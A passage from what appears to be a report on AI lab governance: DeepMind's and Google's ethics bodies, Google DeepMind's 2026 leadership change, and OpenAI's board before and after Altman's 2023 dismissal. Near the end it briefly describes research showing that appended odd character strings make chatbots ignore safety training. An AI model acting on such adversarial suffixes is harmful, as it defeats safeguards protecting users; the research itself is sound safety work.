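According to the New York Times, the ethics board met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman attended, as did Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Suleyman warned that the public would turn against AI if it took people's jobs, but Google's leaders were not persuaded. Four months later Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, a direct competitor, which gave Google a reason not to share DeepMind's plans with them. It is unclear whether the group that met at SpaceX was the body in the contract.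 If it was, the members most independent of Google soon had a conflict of interest.

### Seven years of talks about independence

The founders then looked for a legal structure that would protect the whole lab. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, they told employees that DeepMind would become a "global interest company", according to a Wall Street Journal report of May 2021. Singh (2021) recounts in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that the options they put to Google included a partial spin-out and a structure like those used by nonprofits. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021).

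DeepMind had some bargaining power. Hodson says many of its researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and that Google would rather employ them at arm's length than lose them to Facebook. Page, who ran Google's parent company, Alphabet, was also sympathetic. But DeepMind was losing money. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, took over from Page as head of Alphabet in December 2019, so DeepMind lost its most senior ally while its costs were still rising.

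Google ended the talks in April 2021. The founders had asked for a board that could restrain Google, but from then on an ethics board controlled by Google's managers, and made up mostly of its senior executives, would review DeepMind's work. Fudzilla names two members with DeepMind backgrounds: Suleyman, who had already moved to a job at Google, and Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer.

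Hassabis gained a different kind of influence two years later, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put him in charge of both (Google DeepMind, 2023). He now had far more staff and responsibility for Google's main AI models, but the merger also tied the lab to Google's products. Although he worried about the risks of AI, he was leading Google's effort to catch up after the success of ChatGPT. He felt under attack, and told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Mallaby concludes that the incentives to release AI gradually had crumbled.

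### Patient records and the health reviewers

DeepMind's work in British hospitals tested a different safeguard, a panel of outsiders who could speak publicly. The lab had built Streams, a phone app that warned doctors when a patient might be developing acute kidney injury. In September 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to share patient records for it. In April 2016 Hodson revealed in *New Scientist* that the agreement covered every patient, not only those with kidney problems, and included sensitive details such as HIV status.

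In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free hospital had broken the law by giving DeepMind access to 1.6 million records. Patients had not been properly informed and would not have expected this use of their data. The ruling was against the hospital because the law treated it as responsible for the data and DeepMind as its contractor. The regulator imposed no fine but required the hospital to commission an outside audit. Suleyman, who led the health team, apologised (Fortune, 2019).

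Suleyman had recruited nine unpaid reviewers for DeepMind Health in 2016, after the hospital had already agreed to share the records. Julian Huppert, a scientist and former member of parliament, was the chair. The others were:

- Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*
- John Tooke and Donal O'Donoghue, both senior doctors
- Elisabeth Buggins, who chaired a hospital trust
- Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot who campaigned for safer surgery
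- Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service
- Matthew Taylor, a former adviser to Tony Blair
- Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor

The panel's members knew a great deal about medicine and public services but had no power over the company. Bracken resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed, though DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert replied that the panel was more radical than a board because its members owed the company no confidentiality and could say what they liked.

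The panel's two annual reports support Huppert's point. In the July 2017 report, the panel criticised the lack of clarity in the original agreement with the Royal Free. In the June 2018 report, it asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet later told it to break a promise, a question an ordinary director would have found hard to raise in public.

Within five months, in November 2018, Google announced that its new Google Health division would take over the Streams team. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It then said that the panel was unlikely to suit a global business, and the panel ended. Suleyman lost day-to-day control of the health work. He had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, and DeepMind maintained that this was still true and that no contract would move without the hospital's consent. That narrow promise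 may therefore have held, but the reviewers had already published a warning about the main risk and could not prevent it.

### Google's advisory council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside group of its own, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reports that the council was to have eight members and meet four times that year to discuss topics such as biased algorithms, military work and AI in authoritarian states. The table codes the members by the same rule as the founders.

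| Member | Position in 2019 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studied privacy | Ethicist or social scientist |
| Luciano Floridi | Philosopher at Oxford University | Ethicist or social scientist |
| Joanna Bryson | Computer scientist at the University of Bath | Machine-learning researcher; also ethicist |
| De Kai | Computer scientist in Hong Kong | Machine-learning researcher |
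| Bubacarr Bah | Mathematician in South Africa | Other |
| William Burns | Head of the Carnegie Endowment and former US diplomat | Policy or security official |
| Kay Coles James | Head of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and former US official | Policy or security official |
| Dyan Gibbens | Head of a drone company and Air Force veteran | Entrepreneur or investor; also security official |

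The council had no safety specialists, but its members came from a wider range of occupations than any founding team and included the ethicists and social scientists those teams lacked.

Despite its mix of occupations, Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had held a meeting. More than 2,000 Google employees had signed a petition to remove James, citing her opposition to legal protections for transgender people and her views on immigration. Others had objected to Gibbens because of her company's drones. Acquisti had withdrawn, saying that this was not the right forum for him. Defenders of James's appointment had argued that a council meant to advise on technology for the whole public needed conservatives.

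The dispute was about political views and public records, which a count of occupations leaves out. The advisory body at its center had no power to stop a product. Google's employees had no formal role in choosing the council, but they influenced it more than any member influenced the company.

### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

Google also employed experts on the present harms of AI. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team, and in 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about large language models. They argued that such models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from the web and produce fluent text that readers may trust too much. Google was building such models itself. A manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

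Gebru asked who had objected and on what grounds, and said that if Google did not answer, she would agree a date to leave. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It cited an email she had sent to colleagues criticising its diversity efforts. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the company's account in a message to staff. He wrote that the team had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, although the rules required two weeks, and that the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of the team answered that many papers arrived just as late and that Google was enforcing the rule selectively. Pichai apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff but did not reverse the decision.

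Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, and she said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and sex discrimination. Both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a security rule while collecting evidence of a real grievance.

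The paper passed peer review at an academic conference and came out in March 2021. Its acceptance weakens Google's claim that it was not good enough to publish, although academic reviewers and an employer look for different things. Bender did not work for Google, so the company could take its employees' names off the paper but could not stop her from publishing it.

### Who runs Google DeepMind now

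Hassabis no longer runs the lab day to day. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced on 5 August that he would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He wrote in his memo that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture" (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, a machine-learning researcher who joined DeepMind in 2012 and was its chief technology officer, took over. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu would be a senior vice president under Pichai, without the title of chief executive. He also kept his post as Google's chief AI architect.

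People at the lab disagree with Google about what the change means. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said power was moving from London to Google's California headquarters, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson denied this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research freedom. The lab's main problem that summer was commercial, because its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed several release dates. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed and called for "absolute intention and velocity".

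Decisions on releases start inside the lab. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models, according to Google's yearly report on AI responsibility (Google, 2026). Another body, the AGI Futures Council, consists of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members. Pichai can overrule Kavukcuoglu, and Alphabet's directors can replace Pichai. Page and Brin effectively elect those directors because their special shares carry about half of all votes. Hassabis can advise, but none of the August announcements gave him a veto as chair.

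*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the lab's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), welcomed the stricter security standard but called the new governance section thin, because the lab still relies on its own judgment with little accountability to outsiders. Under laws such as California's, Google can face penalties for breaking its framework, which it writes itself.

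The ban on military use shows how much the chain of command matters. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage. It dropped that promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider, according to Nolan. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after trying for months to change the decision from inside. London staff began campaigning for a union, which Google has declined to recognise voluntarily.

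In the 2025 announcement they signed, Hassabis and another executive argued that democracies should lead in AI and work with governments on national security, so Google did not simply overrule DeepMind's founders on this. Hassabis may have changed his mind as the technology and world politics changed, or he may have accepted a change he could not prevent. His background was the same in 2014 and 2025, so it can't explain both positions.

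### What the experts could and could not do

The bodies differed in their members and even more in their powers. "Unknown" in the table means that the terms are not public.

| Body | Who sat on it | Could it block a decision? | Could it publish? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, 2014 | Reportedly the three founders; other names secret | Reportedly, but only over AGI | No known reports | One known meeting |
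| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2016 | Doctors, officials, an editor, an investor and others | No | Yes | Ended after Google took over the health work |
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Academics, policy figures and an entrepreneur | No | Unknown | Closed after nine days |
| Review board, 2021 | Mostly senior Google executives | Unknown | No known reports | Unknown |
| Launch Review forum, current | Google DeepMind staff | Yes | Google publishes the model reports | Still operating |

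Experts had the most lasting effect when they could publish. The health reviewers publicly asked Alphabet the right question, and the language-model paper reached other researchers because one author worked outside Google. Neither changed who made the decisions. The founders' contract might have, but it depended on an event that has not been publicly declared, and secrecy meant outsiders could not tell if Google ignored the contract.

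Google or DeepMind created each outside body and could let it lapse when the business changed, and none of these bodies could choose its own members. Employees sometimes had more influence. Google let the Maven contract expire after thousands of them protested, and it closed the 2019 council. But it did not reinstate Gebru, although a similar number signed a letter supporting her, and it kept the Pentagon agreement despite the 2026 protest. Employees seem to have succeeded when Google had little to lose by conceding, though four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

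The effects of an ethics body's membership and its power can't be separated in Google's record, because Google gave the widest mix of outsiders the weakest role and gave real authority to its own managers. Google never tried giving a veto to a panel like the health reviewers, which might have worked well or might have blocked useful medical software.

### The case for the parent company

A defender of Google could say that these outside bodies were never the main safeguard. A large listed company employs lawyers, privacy engineers and security teams, and has a reputation and other businesses to protect. Its internal reviewers can see unreleased products and reject them before the public hears of them. None of the outside bodies is known to have stopped a product, but Reuters reported in 2021 that a review committee at Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI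 to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might repeat racial and gender bias.

Google was also slow to release chatbots before 2022, partly because it feared embarrassing mistakes. In May 2024 it became the third of the leading AI companies to publish a safety framework, by the outside review's count. Google's founders had no background in AI risk, so this evidence suggests that ordinary corporate caution explains some of the behavior that one might otherwise credit to DeepMind's influence.

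Relying on such staff is risky because they apply the company's rules, and managers can change those rules. Google's reviewers could reject weapons work while the 2018 promise stood, but they had much less basis for doing so after the company removed it. Google's caution about chatbots weakened in the same way after ChatGPT made delay commercially risky. The Royal Free case shows that independence from the parent company also carries risk. DeepMind was running its health work largely by itself when it shared in that failure, and a larger legal department might have caught the problem.

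Separation from Google would not have freed DeepMind from commercial pressure either. DeepMind was losing £282 million a year even before the cost of training modern models, so on its own it would have needed other investors or a product to sell. OpenAI began without a parent company and still had to raise money, though its nonprofit board kept the formal powers that DeepMind's founders had failed to get.

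## OpenAI's board up to the dismissal of Sam Altman

From 2019 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit company. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and a majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval. On 17 November 2023 the board announced that it had dismissed Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

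### From two founders to nine directors

Altman and Musk were the only directors when OpenAI began in December 2015. Fan and Nguyen quote an early email in which Altman proposed to Musk that five people govern the lab and decide how to use its technology "for the good of the world" whenever the answer was not obvious. Altman also admitted that he had "very little" experience with nonprofits.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined the board. He later described the seat as part of the grant and a way to help with governance at an early stage. He and another director, whom Fan and Nguyen could not identify, oversaw the lab's safety and governance work. Karnofsky had spent most of his career running organisations that evaluate charities, so he counts here as an executive rather than a safety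 specialist. Brockman and Sutskever first appear as directors in the tax filing for 2017.

Musk left in February 2018. OpenAI said he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, while journalists reported that he had proposed taking over the lab and that the other leaders had refused. Four people from the technology business joined that year:

- Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and venture capitalist
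- Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora and had been Facebook's chief technology officer
- Tasha McCauley, chief executive of GeoSim, a start-up that makes digital models of cities
- Sue Yoon, from the venture capital firm First Round

Shivon Zilis, a former venture investor who worked at Musk's company Neuralink, had joined the board by March 2019. Two people with policy backgrounds joined in 2021: Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and Republican congressman, and Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University institute that studies technology and security, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky resigned in autumn 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic.

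OpenAI's records are inconsistent about who was a director. Its tax filing for 2017 reports eight board members but names six. In March 2019 the company announced a board that included Zilis but not Yoon, while its new homepage, published the same day, listed Yoon but not Zilis. The table uses the March 2019 announcement and, for 2022, the tax filing. D'Angelo counts as an engineer and an entrepreneur, and Toner as a policy specialist and a safety specialist.

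| Main earlier work | December 2015 (2 directors) | March 2019 (8) | End of 2022 (9) | 16 November 2023 (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineer | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Entrepreneur or investor | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Corporate executive | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy or security official | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ethicist or social scientist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
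| Linked to effective altruism by Fan and Nguyen | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Employed by OpenAI | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Toner was the only safety expert by occupation on the board that dismissed Altman, although people often describe it as a board of safety experts. She and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, but McCauley had worked mainly in technology companies.

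### Three departures and a swing vote

The board lost three of its nine members in 2023 and replaced none of them. Hoffman left in March because of possible conflicts with his AI investments, Zilis left the same month, and Hurd left in July to run for president.

These departures hardly changed the mix of occupations, as entrepreneurs and investors went from five of nine directors to three of six. They changed the voting much more, because a majority of the full board fell from five votes to four, the number of directors who voted to dismiss Altman. All those who left were outsiders, so OpenAI's employees went from a third of the board to half. The three remaining outsiders, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, needed an employee's vote for a majority, and Sutskever provided it.

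In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, taken under oath in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He evidently expected some of the departed directors to protect Altman, though this can't be checked because Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd never had to vote on the removal. By his account, the board's ability to act depended on personal relationships, which a list of the directors' occupations would not show.

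### The evidence from Musk's lawsuit

Much of what the public knows about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. A federal court in Oakland, California, heard the case over three weeks in spring 2026. The advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the jury was not asked to decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

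The witnesses spoke under oath, but several had something to gain or lose. Musk owns a rival lab, and Zilis has four children with him. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, now runs her own AI company. Sutskever does too, though he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

Toner and Zilis both said that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board. Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. She was not surprised. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she testified, as quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Zilis said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times'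 *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner has no tie to Musk comparable to Zilis's, so her account makes Zilis's more credible. OpenAI had called ChatGPT a research preview and did not foresee its success, which may explain why it didn't tell the board about this release, but not why Toner was used to the board being uninformed.

### The case against Altman

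Murati had put her complaints to Altman in writing by the end of September 2022. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes her as writing that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos. She also wrote that the company's main goal had become $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how the company reached it.

Over the following year she shared such concerns with Sutskever. He told the court that the two had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In autumn 2023 he approached Toner and then talked to the other outside directors. One of them, probably D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. Sutskever replied with a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining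 his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, through an expiring link, because he thought Altman would otherwise "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

The evidence was thin for a 52-page document. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever included a claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he never checked it with Lightcap. He named several people who could confirm his account but did not speak to them, and he knew of no director who had. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He told the lawyers that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, but he did not withdraw the accusations.

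One allegation directly concerned safety. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed models before release. Peters reports in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety* that Murati testified Altman had falsely told her the legal department had excused a new model from this review. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo without knowing whether the model was eventually reviewed.

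Meanwhile, Altman and Toner were in a separate dispute over a policy paper she co-wrote in October 2023 on how governments and companies can show that their promises are sincere. The paper compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. Toner and her co-authors argued that Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude to avoid speeding up a race, while the release of ChatGPT had overshadowed OpenAI's own safety efforts. Sutskever remembered the paper mainly as praise for Anthropic, and considered it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and at one point supported the idea, but a few weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

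### From the vote to Altman's return

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. On Friday they announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, got roughly a minute's notice. The four also removed Brockman from the board. They wanted him to stay as OpenAI's president, but he resigned that day.

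The executive team met the board over the weekend and warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible as a statement of a nonprofit director's duty, which is to the mission and not the organisation's survival, but it was disastrous for keeping the staff. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case.

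Sutskever also described a proposal, made that weekend, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said he did not know which side made first contact. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the directors, but the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner disputed this in a public reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute, saying that she had not made the call happen and that he was wrong about the other directors' support. No minutes of the call are public.

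By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to employ OpenAI's staff, California Insider reported from the trial. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was worried that employees would leave in large numbers, according to Courthouse News. He wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding their own company or joining Google or Musk. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering to spend up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman.

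On Sunday D'Angelo looked for a new set of directors that both sides could accept, but Altman and Nadella rejected what he proposed. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, and said it stood by its decision to dismiss Altman. At about 2:30 on Monday morning Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

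By the end of Monday the directors' position had collapsed. Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed the letter threatening to follow them, and Field puts the final number above 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The employees wanted the directors to resign and two new independent directors to take over. They suggested Hurd, who had left the board in July, as one of the two.

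The two sides announced a deal late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman returned as executives without board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) credits Microsoft with a key behind-the-scenes role in Altman's return and the changes to the company's governance. Text messages shown at the trial support this, showing that Microsoft executives helped vet the people who would oversee their business partner, although Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board. Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed possible directors with Altman, and one of the executives responded to the suggestion of Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire.

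### The argument about effective altruism

Fan and Nguyen put much of the blame on a like-minded group. They describe Karnofsky, Toner and McCauley as adherents of effective altruism and argue that the movement's concern with the far future sometimes led the board to neglect problems critical to OpenAI's success. They also see a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had close ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. But they say only that the directors' commitments "may have influenced" decisions, and they cite no vote or message in which a director gave the movement's ideas as a reason.

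The vote is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Toner and McCauley had only two of the six votes, so they needed D'Angelo and Sutskever, neither of whom Fan and Nguyen link to the movement. The accusations came from Sutskever and Murati, who worked at the company every day, not from the directors with outside ties. If these directors were a faction, they disagreed about a great deal. Sutskever had recently supported removing Toner, and he opposed the merger with Anthropic.

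Other directors had conflicts of interest unrelated to effective altruism. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chatbot service that Fan and Nguyen regard as a competitor to OpenAI, though he has called the two companies collaborators. Hoffman had left the board because of his investments. A board of investors would also have had conflicts of interest, though different ones.

Still, the two votes were necessary. If two of Altman's friends from venture capital had held those seats, the motion would have failed four to two. Toner's remark about the company's destruction also suggests an unusual willingness to put the mission ahead of the business, which an investor with money in OpenAI would probably not have shared. That willingness could have come from effective altruism, from taking the nonprofit's charter literally, or from having no shares to lose, and the testimony doesn't show which.

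### Candour, management and safety

The former directors give a simpler reason: they could not believe what Altman told them. McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies and the worries of senior managers, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and said that others in the company were copying his dishonesty. Toner described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single decisive act. When Musk's lawyer put it to Altman under cross-examination that business partners had called him deceptive and a liar, he said, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

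Dario Amodei, who was not among those who voted, had similar complaints. He also compiled memos about Altman, and the New Yorker called the collected documents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as reported in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, before Toner joined the board, so she could not have prompted his original grievances. But he later founded a competitor, which is a reason to treat his notes with caution.

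A committee formed by Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and the firm finished in March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported its conclusion that the board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI published only a summary, which did not explain what caused the loss of trust. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he had to be removed would have been awkward for them. Sutskever saw no reason to doubt their independence, but said he was too far removed to judge the investigation.

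Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related", which seems to agree with WilmerHale, but she also accused Altman of misleading her about a safety review. A management concern can also be a safety concern because outside directors do not test models themselves. They rely on managers to tell them which tests the staff ran and which reviews a model skipped, so a chief executive who misleads them about small matters could also mislead them about a dangerous model. McCauley connected management and safety in her testimony, saying that the board's doubts were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. David Schizer, a nonprofit law expert paid by Musk's side, assumed the allegations were true and testified that a board could not accept a chief executive lying about a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe.

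On this reading, directors of any profession might have dismissed Altman. Zilis, an investor, objected to how ChatGPT was released, and D'Angelo, an entrepreneur, voted with Toner, the policy specialist, to remove him. But the nine-member board did not dismiss Altman over ChatGPT, although outside directors such as Toner learned of it only after the launch. By November 2023, the outside directors had Sutskever's memo, and three other directors had left the board. The record can't show which change mattered more, and Sutskever might never have written the memo if those three had stayed.

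The four directors all had some independence from Altman. The outsiders held no shares in OpenAI. Sutskever did, but said he was not concerned about losing their value. The four worked in research, policy and two kinds of technology business, so the case gives little support to the idea that only safety specialists will confront a chief executive. It gives somewhat more support to having directors who do not depend on him for money or friendship.

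### Staff shares, Microsoft's servers and a missing explanation

Whatever the directors' motives, the board had little choice but to back down once the employees and Microsoft opposed it, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The chapter concedes that it "can only speculate" about what the directors understood, but the financial interests are well documented. OpenAI's employees were expecting to sell some of their shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital. While Altman was out, outside investors were withdrawing from such sales and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. The Thrive sale closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, almost triple its $29 billion valuation a year earlier.

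Microsoft could also hurt OpenAI by cutting off its servers, which Altman had once told an interviewer would leave the lab's work "effectively paralyzed." There is no sign that Nadella made this threat in November 2023, and he had little need to. His job offer allowed employees to threaten to resign without risking unemployment, and it gave Altman somewhere to go if the board held firm.

Money probably wasn't the employees' only reason for signing the letter. The directors had told them almost nothing, and McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Someone who knew only that a successful chief executive had been fired on a Friday afternoon could have signed out of loyalty or alarm. Sutskever had wrongly expected the staff not to feel strongly either way.

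Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and the directors had put her in charge, but she did not tell her team how much her own complaints had contributed. In Field's account, she wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve. Toner thought this was backwards, because Murati's support would have made it legitimate. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". But Khaleej Times reported that Murati testified she had wanted Altman to remain, had asked the directors for a fuller justification, and feared that the company was "completely blowing up".

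A different board might therefore have changed the result. One that had checked the memo's allegations, secured Murati's public support and prepared an explanation might at least have divided the staff. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". Nadella, who said he could not get clear reasons from them, called it "amateur city". Of the directors who had left that year, Hoffman was the best placed to prepare Microsoft, because he also sat on its board. But he might have warned Altman too, and the four had consulted so few people because they needed secrecy.

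OpenAI's board may have had a gap similar to one in Chile's public hospitals, where knowledge of medicine was not enough without training in management. The board had some directors who understood AI and its risks, but none whose main career had been running a large organisation through disputes of this kind. It is uncertain whether a director with that experience would have won, and he or she might have predicted how the staff and Microsoft would react and decided not to dismiss Altman.

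Neither the employees nor Microsoft could remove the directors, who gave up their seats in a negotiated deal. The directors could have stayed and kept legal control of OpenAI. But if everyone who signed the letter had left, the company would have had few employees and no obvious way to train another model. Its researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority over them.

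## OpenAI's rebuilt board from 2023 to 2026

When Altman returned in November 2023, the software executive Bret Taylor became chair of a three-member board that also included D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers. Changes in the board's membership allow a before-and-after comparison within one company. If safety specialists on a board make a lab more cautious, OpenAI should have become less cautious after Toner left and more cautious after Christiano arrived in September 2026.

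### Who joined and who left

The table lists everyone who has sat on the nonprofit's board since the deal.

| Director | Served | Main earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | From 2018 | Engineer; entrepreneur |
| Bret Taylor | From November 2023 | Engineer; entrepreneur; corporate executive (Salesforce) |
| Larry Summers | November 2023 to November 2025 | Social scientist (economist); policy official (US Treasury secretary) |
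| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | From March 2024 | Corporate executive (Gates Foundation); other (physician) |
| Nicole Seligman | From March 2024 | Corporate executive (Sony); other (lawyer) |
| Fidji Simo | March 2024 to 2025 | Corporate executive (the grocery delivery company Instacart) |
| Sam Altman | Returned March 2024 | Entrepreneur or investor |
| Paul Nakasone | From June 2024 | Security official |
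| Zico Kolter | From August 2024 | Machine-learning researcher |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | From January 2025 | Investor |
| David Vélez | From July 2026 | Entrepreneur |
| Robin Vince | From July 2026 | Corporate executive |
| Paul Christiano | From September 2026 | Safety specialist; machine-learning researcher; policy official |

The board that dismissed Altman had one safety specialist and no corporate executives. By the end of 2024, four of the nine directors were corporate executives and none was a safety specialist. OpenAI employees held half the seats before the dismissal, and Altman is now the only employee among eleven directors.

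Simo left to become an OpenAI executive, and Summers resigned after his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein became public. Neither departure had an obvious link to safety.

The newest executives on OpenAI's board came from banking. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports that Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Vince, head of the American custody bank BNY, joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Dina interprets the appointments as preparation for a share listing, which OpenAI was considering for as early as 2027.

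Kolter is the hardest director to classify. He is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and much of his research is on how to make AI systems fail. In 2023 he and his colleagues showed that adding strings of odd-looking characters to a request could make chatbots ignore their safety training. The table lists him as a machine-learning researcher because that describes most of his career. By that classification, OpenAI's board had no safety specialist for almost three years, but if Kolter counts as one, the gap lasted nine months.

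### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

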